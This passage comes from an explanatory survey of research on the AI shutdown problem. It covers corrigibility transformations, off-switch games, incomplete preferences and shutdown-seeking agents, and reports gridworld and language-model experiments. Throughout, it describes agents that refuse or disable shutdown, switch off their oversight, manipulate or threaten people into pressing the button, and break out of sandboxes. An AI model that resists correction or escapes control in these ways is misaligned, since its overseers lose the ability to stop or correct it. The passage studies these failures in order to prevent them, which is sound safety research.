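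Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. In the repaired design, the imagined agents are physically identical to the real one, so a device has no difference to detect. The problem again comes from the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility.

Under this design, the agent also wastes production, because it invests as if people will never press the button. In one run, it gave up a full step of production to install equipment for building petrol cars faster, and people pressed the button before it could use the equipment.

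### Scoring each action as if the agent had refused

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, begins by letting the agent refuse any update to its goal, without penalty, each time it acts. This includes shutdown, which Hudson treats as an update that gives the agent the goal of switching off immediately. An agent that can refuse without penalty has no reason to put effort into sabotaging the shutdown button.

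Hudson then removes the reason to refuse updates. For each action, the agent gets a reward equal to the long-run value it predicts for that action if it refuses updates, whether or not it accepts them. It also gets a small bonus for accepting. It receives the whole amount at once and gives no weight to later rewards.

For example, suppose a robot can go directly to its task, which is worth 10 if nobody stops it, or first make a detour to unplug its off switch, which reduces the value to 9. If it goes directly and accepts shutdown, people will probably stop it, so that option is worth only 1 to the original goal. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are:

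| Action | Under the original goal | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | **10** | 10 |
| Detour, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept | 9 | 9.1 |
| Direct, accept | 1 | **10.1** |

The robot has no reason to provoke a shutdown request, because it receives the bonus for accepting shutdown whether or not a request comes. A robot that misbehaved to alarm its operators would get the same 0.1, minus whatever reward it lost by misbehaving. It matters that the robot ignores later rewards, because otherwise it would have a reason to stay on and collect more bonuses.

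The agent doesn't gain by building the arm in the coin example either. The score for building it is what the agent expects if it builds the arm and then refuses the shutdown, and this average includes the worlds where the coin lands tails. Hudson also gives the agent its reward after it chooses an action but before it acts, so it can't raise the reward by using the action to change its own beliefs.

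Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if update requests had no effect on its goal. An agent that sought or avoided updates would fail this test. The main theorem is that the transformation makes a goal corrigible without reducing performance before the first request, assuming the rest of the world doesn't react to which goal the agent has.

### The gridworld experiments

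Hudson tested the transformation on small neural networks in two gridworlds, simple maps that an agent crosses square by square. In the first, the agent earned a reward of 32 for reaching a goal square. On the way it had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile stood for a proper shutdown request and the other for an improper one, and each had a button that disabled it. Agents in all but one group could also refuse the proper request. The right behaviour was to disable only the improper tile and to accept a proper shutdown.

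Hudson trained 64 agents of each kind. With both tiles active, they behaved as follows:

| Agent | Accepted proper shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the proper tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89.1% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary goal | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| Reward of 2 for shutdown | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| Reward of 128 for shutdown | 9.4% | 75.0% | 10.9% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |

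The transformed agents accepted the request about as often as they could, given that the tile worked only 90% of the time. When the proper tile was inactive, they always reached the goal. Agents that couldn't refuse went out of their way to disable the request in 62.5% of cases, and in 79.7% when the improper tile was already off. This supports Hudson's reasoning that an agent will sacrifice reward to avoid shutdown if it can't refuse without a penalty.

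When the tile failed to send a request, agents offered a reward of 128 for shutdown could earn the most by stepping back onto it until it sent one, but none did. This is only weak evidence that such a reward doesn't make agents seek shutdown, because most of these agents refused shutdown even though its reward was four times that of the goal. Hudson had first trained every agent on routes in which it refused shutdown, and 1,024 further episodes were apparently too few for this group to discover the reward.

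In the second gridworld, agents got a reward of 1 for each fruit they picked, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it usually triggered a request to switch to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Ordinary agents refused almost every time. Where fruit was plentiful, ordinary agents picked 7.8 supervised fruits per run, while agents that couldn't refuse picked only 0.3 and also gathered less ripe fruit.

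This time, a large reward for accepting updates (64) did change behaviour. Agents with this reward accepted an update in 96% of runs where fruit was plentiful, but in only 74% where it was scarce. The transformed agents accepted one in 98% and 95% of runs, respectively. Agents with the large reward also showed some sign of seeking updates, as they often ignored ripe fruit and went after supervised fruit when the only fruit next to them was ripe. But Hudson did not observe the full strategy the reward favours, which is to skip ripe fruit and head for a supervised one as fast as possible. Where fruit was scarce, agents with the large reward picked fewer supervised fruits than the transformed agents.

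When Hudson described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt, without training them on it, the average rate at which they disabled their oversight fell from 73% to 1%.

### Limits of the transformation

The agent needs good predictions of what its actions are worth to choose correctly between going directly and making a detour. If the robot in the example wrongly values the detour at 11, it unplugs its off switch, and requests it would have accepted can't reach it. The bonus works even if the predictions are wrong, because accepting and refusing use the same prediction. Training also tends to eliminate refusals, which leaves less evidence of what refusing is worth. Hudson points out that steps without a request still provide some evidence, since accepting and refusing then lead to the same results.

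The theorem doesn't cover goals that value survival or shutdown for its own sake. If an agent has such a goal, the transformation removes its reasons for resisting updates as a means to something else, but can't make the goal itself corrigible.

An update may also serve an agent's ordinary goal, for instance by improving its abilities. For such cases, Hudson suggests scoring each action by the value of refusing or accepting, whichever is higher. This preserves performance, but it can bring back the agent's reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose an agent expects −5 from carrying on and 0 from being off. Under this rule, provoking a shutdown request and accepting it scores about 0, so the agent has a reason to provoke one.

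An extension of the method covers successors by letting the agent refuse updates for them as well as for itself, but it assumes that the designers know which actions would create an incorrigible successor.

Finally, the transformation does not strictly discourage actions that prevent updates without lowering the agent's score. If unplugging the switch took the robot no extra time, both routes would score 10.1 and it could take either. If the detour saved time, the robot would take it. Hudson, much like Holtman, advises building the equipment so that disrupting it lowers the agent's score.

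## Uncertain goals, missing preferences and a deliberate wish for shutdown

People usually have a reason for pressing an off switch, and an agent that wants to help them could treat the press as information about its plans. The designs described so far don't use that information. They either compensate the agent for a press or keep the press out of its calculations, whatever the person's reason.

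### Deferring to a better-informed human

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that wants what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The agent has a plan. It can bypass the off switch and carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human approve it or switch the agent off. The human knows what the plan is worth to her, and having the agent off is worth 0.

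Suppose the agent thinks the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to a human who never errs has an expected value of 6, because she approves the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and that it is strictly better if the agent thinks the plan could either help or harm. This result requires that her decision to press the switch depend on the plan's value. If she pressed it at random, the expected value of deferring would fall between those of acting and being off, so the agent would gain nothing by waiting for her.

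Real people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, the scores are:

| Option | Plan is good with probability 0.6 | Plan is good with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | 6 − 10e | 4 − 10e |

In the first case, the agent defers to the human if e is below 0.4 and bypasses the switch if e is above 0.4. With the odds reversed, the threshold is still 0.4, but above it the agent switches itself off, because it expects the plan to do harm and doesn't trust the human to stop it. It has no reason to frighten anyone into pressing the button, since switching itself off gives it the same 0 as being switched off by a human.

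In this example, the agent defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the agent's best guess. If the agent is 99% sure that the plan is good, it defers only if the human errs less than 1% of the time. So the more an agent learns about what people want, the less reason it has to defer to them. Sometimes that is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

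### When deference fails

Soares and colleagues had already objected in 2015 to relying on uncertainty about values. Programmers can also make mistakes in specifying the uncertainty, and the agent then has the usual reason to resist correction. For example, if they leave out the possibility that the plan is harmful, the agent is certain that the plan is worth 10 and would regard any press of the switch as a mistake. Deferring to a human who errs one time in a hundred scores 9.9 on average, so the agent bypasses the switch.

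Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds two objections that hold even if the programmers make no such mistake. The first is that the agent may not value learning. Deferring benefits the agent by giving it free information, and I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse, provided the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn information down because the information could mislead it. An agent that allows for errors in its own updating may also turn it down. A designer could avoid building the first kind, though Neth replies that many people are cautious in this way and may want their agents to be. The second kind is harder to avoid, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general. Neth's argument shows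 only that such an agent would refuse information in some situations, and these could be rare.

The other objection is that the agent may misread the human. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking her first raises this to only 40.5, because Rob is already 90% sure she would like the booking. If Rob sometimes mistakes yes for no and no for yes, each percentage point of error lowers the expected value of asking by 0.41, so Rob will book without asking if the error rate is just over 1.2%.

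*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a blog post about the learning framework behind the off-switch game, reaches a similar conclusion by changing the assumptions that the game happens only once, that the human is rational, and that asking carries no penalty. In its first example, the agent stops asking a human who never errs once the penalty for asking exceeds 4. But the post also suggests that imperfect deference might still prevent the worst outcomes. The arithmetic supports this if the agent recognises the danger. Suppose a plan has a 99% chance of being worth 10 and a 1% chance of being worth −10,000. Acting without asking scores about −90, while deferring to a human who errs one time in twenty scores about 4.4, so the agent defers.

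### Thornley's theorems

An agent that doesn't care what people want has no such reason to defer. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, looks for conditions on an agent's preferences that would keep it from interfering even so. The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press. The theorem makes six assumptions:

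1. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. It predicts what it will do at the next step and takes this into account now.
3. It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, apart from the consequences.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind probability shifting from one to the other.
5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
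6. It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A, with B as the alternative, to a lower one.

Such an agent reliably tries to prevent or cause a press, whichever shifts probability towards the outcome it prefers.

The agent would leave the button alone if it had no preference about whether it was pressed. A second theorem shows that this is rare if we also assume completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory, and always prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent between the two in at most six. A third theorem shows that an agent patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later will, in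 some cases, also give up something now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and a more patient agent will give up more.

Thornley then considers which of the assumptions a designer could drop. Utility indifference drops the first, with the problems already described. Thornley proposes dropping completeness instead.

### Trajectories that the agent doesn't rank

Suppose the fact-finding agent is indifferent between a short trajectory with 4 facts and a long one with 4 facts. The agent prefers a long trajectory with 5 facts to the long one with 4, so it must also prefer the 5-fact trajectory to the short one. It therefore has a reason to prevent shutdown even if doing so gains it only one more fact.

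Thornley's proposal leaves short and long trajectories unranked. The agent still prefers 5 facts to 4 when the trajectories are the same length, but it doesn't consider either long trajectory better than the short one, worse, or equally good. Adding one fact to the long trajectory, or even a thousand, therefore doesn't make the agent prefer it to the short one.

In this work, having no preference between two options means choosing between them at random, which sounds alarming if the options are accepting and resisting shutdown. Thornley's answer rests on the fact that real agents rarely control exactly when they stop. Nearly every option leaves some chance of a short trajectory and some chance of a long one. For such options, as Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, explain, Thornley derives a further rule from the missing preferences and some other conditions:

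Score of an option = sum, over all possible lengths, of its expected utility given that length

The probability of each length doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose leaving the button alone is worth 2 in a short trajectory and 10 in a long one, for a score of 12. If interfering, whether to prevent a press or cause one, uses up 1 unit in both, its score is 1 + 9 = 10. The agent therefore leaves the button alone, as if it were certain that it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown.

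But the formula conditions on trajectory length, much as the 2015 correction term conditions on the button not being pressed, so the coin toss may cause a problem here too. Suppose a long trajectory is worth 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, while a short one is always worth 0. Watching the coin scores 0 for the short trajectory plus 5 for the long one. Building an arm that presses the button on tails scores 0 + 10, because a long trajectory then happens only on heads, so the formula, read literally, makes the agent build the arm.

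### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried a training method for this on simple agents, and Cullen and colleagues extended it to neural networks and a language model. The agent collects coins in a gridworld until a fixed shutdown time, which it can delay by stepping on a button. It plays each map many times without remembering earlier rounds, and coins are worth less to it if it keeps choosing the same length:

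Reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × coin value ÷ the most it could collect in a trajectory of that length

Here i is the round number, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant below 1 (0.9 in the experiments with neural networks). Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, the method multiplies the agent's reward by 0.81 if it chooses the long one again and by about 1.23 if it switches. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing each length at random with equal probability.

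Cullen and colleagues measured the neural networks' usefulness and neutrality on 200 maps not seen in training. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is how randomly it chooses a length, and equals 1 for an even split between two lengths. Agents trained with one standard learning algorithm scored 0.74 for usefulness and 0.75 for neutrality, and those trained with another scored 0.75 and 0.77. A neutrality of 0.75 means choosing one length about 79% of the time. These agents were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, possibly because choosing at random kept them from overfitting to the training maps. The language model, tested on written descriptions of similar choices, scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

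A perfectly neutral agent delays shutdown half the time in these gridworlds, so the neutrality score measures the lack of a preference, not obedience. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a test closer to the original problem. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred, a situation unlike their training. The training roughly halved the average probability that they would make this trade. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's, which started lower at 0.42, fell to 0.23. Before training, the trade was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts. Afterward, it was the most likely choice on 1% of prompts for Qwen and none for Llama. Both models still fell short of Thornley's rule, since an agent that fully followed it would never make the trade.

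### Objections to the theorem and the remedy

Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down, and that a request can change what the agent prefers. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A shutdown request gives an agent evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, so the agent may then prefer to shut down. If it also respects people's wishes, it will care whether it defied a request, which violates the third assumption.

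This is the reasoning of the off-switch game, and it works only if the agent cares about people to some degree. Thornley has no known published reply to Thorstad's paper, but Thornley's 2024 paper anticipates much of the objection. It treats the shutdown button as a precaution in case nobody manages to build agents that do what people want. It also argues that "button manipulation" is too complex a concept for anyone to be confident that training has produced a strong and general aversion to it. Thorstad counters that an agent can fall well short of perfect alignment and still heed an emphatic warning about a catastrophe. That may be true of most agents, but the off switch matters most for agents that would ignore such a warning.

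Thorstad's other objection is that neutrality lowers performance. In one gridworld, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before the default shutdown time, or delay shutdown and collect one worth 4. An agent that maximizes coins always takes the 4, while a neutral agent averages 3. Both receive the maximum usefulness score, because the score compares the coins an agent collects only with the most it could have collected before the shutdown time it chose. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51, and the loss grows without limit as that coin's value increases.

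Cullen and colleagues accept that the total number of coins is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. But an agent that did well on that measure would have to prefer longer trajectories, and that preference leads to resisting shutdown. Thornley also argues that neutral agents can be useful outside gridworlds, where they would plan for every possible trajectory length instead of choosing one at random. Even there, some loss of usefulness seems unavoidable. A neutral agent would presumably spend no resources on avoiding accidents that would end its work, just as a person who was certain that nothing could change their chance of dying wouldn't bother with a seat belt.

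Hudson describes an agent with a tiny chance of surviving shutdown. The formula gives this chance as much weight as the near certainty that shutdown will work. Suppose that after the shutdown button is pressed, tidying up is worth 3 if shutdown works and 0 if it fails, while starting a new project is worth 0 if shutdown works and 5 if it fails. The agent starts the project even if shutdown fails only one time in a million. Thornley's framework partly answers this by allowing unequal weights for different lengths, as long as the agent's actions can't change them. A designer could give unlikely lengths very little weight, but fixed weights will be wrong whenever the real chances change.

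Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, respond to the theorems differently. They make the value of being off depend on what the human has asked for, and give the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for evading it. They acknowledge that such a preference would be hard to learn from data on human choices.

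### Agents built to want shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, abandon neutrality and propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. People get useful work from such an agent by blocking its access to the off switch until it completes a task. For example, they might keep the switch in a safe with a cryptographic lock. An agent that can't break the code has to work for access. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, so the goal acts as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

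They also argue that shutdown is easier to define and reward than something like human flourishing. An agent that has shut down can do nothing more, whereas one that wants to make a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, and may keep using resources to make sure. Training could still give an agent a slightly different goal. An agent that came to value pressing the shutdown button, rather than being off, would have a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. One that expected only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people from making it permanent.

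The main objection, raised in 2015, is that such an agent will manipulate or threaten people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson treat this as a sign that the designers have set up the agent's surroundings badly. If an agent that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures until someone turns it off, the designers can build a new version for which working is a better route to shutdown than misbehaving. One method is a slow shutdown, which first cuts the agent's computing power so far that it can no longer manipulate anyone. Another suggestion is to use these agents only to test the development process, then deploy agents with other goals. This avoids manipulation of users but gives up the tripwire after deployment.

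Learning from failures works if the early ones do little harm, such as disturbing pictures. It is much less reassuring if the agent's first attempt is a serious threat. Goldstein and Robinson point out that people who notice an agent trying to take control can let it shut down. This would end the immediate danger, but it would also give the agent what it wanted, and doing so during training would reward threats. A slow shutdown helps only if people are willing to stick to it while the threat remains. Goldstein and Robinson leave open the possibility that nobody can design a safe environment for a superintelligent agent of this kind.

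### Two sandboxes and a button

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes the barriers in more detail. In this design, the agent's primary goal is to shut down quickly and without disturbing the world, and it does useful work only as its second choice. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are software enclosures that restrict what it can do. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has a simple off switch just outside it.

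Any ability that would worry the designers should give the agent a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, they could set up a website that shuts the agent down on the first visit, so that an agent with unrestricted web access would use it to shut itself down. To guard against manipulation, they could add puzzles about what other people believe and let the agent out if it solves them. The puzzles must be easier than manipulating a real person, but it is hard to judge in advance whether they are.

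Conitzer's informal theorem concludes that people will never create an AI with dangerous abilities. It assumes that for every dangerous level of ability there is a lower level for which four things are true:

1. Any AI at or above the lower level can break out of the inner sandbox.
2. People test an AI between the two levels before they try a stronger one.
3. That AI immediately breaks out and presses the button.
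4. People then stop creating stronger AI.

Anyone who created a dangerous AI would already have tested a weaker one that broke out and switched itself off, and by the fourth assumption they would have stopped there. The proof is short because it relies almost entirely on its assumptions, which Conitzer calls rather strong. The third is that the agent will pursue its goal as intended. The fourth is that developers would stop after such a test, but Conitzer fears they would instead keep strengthening the inner sandbox to get more work out of the AI, until one became dangerous without being able to reach the button.

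An agent that wants to be shut down might also create other agents first. Conitzer suggests it could do this to make sure its own shutdown succeeds. Goldstein and Robinson describe a case in which people promise an agent shutdown in return for paperclips, and it builds specialised agents to make them. They argue that the agent would want the new agents to be safe for the same reasons human designers do, and might well give them the goal of shutdown too. But those reasons last only as long as it needs their help, because an agent that cares only about its own shutdown has no stake in what they do afterwards. Under Conitzer's theorem, the ability to launch other AIs counts as dangerous, so the inner sandbox must open before the agent acquires that ability. This is hard to arrange for software, because starting another program may take less skill than escaping from even a weak sandbox.
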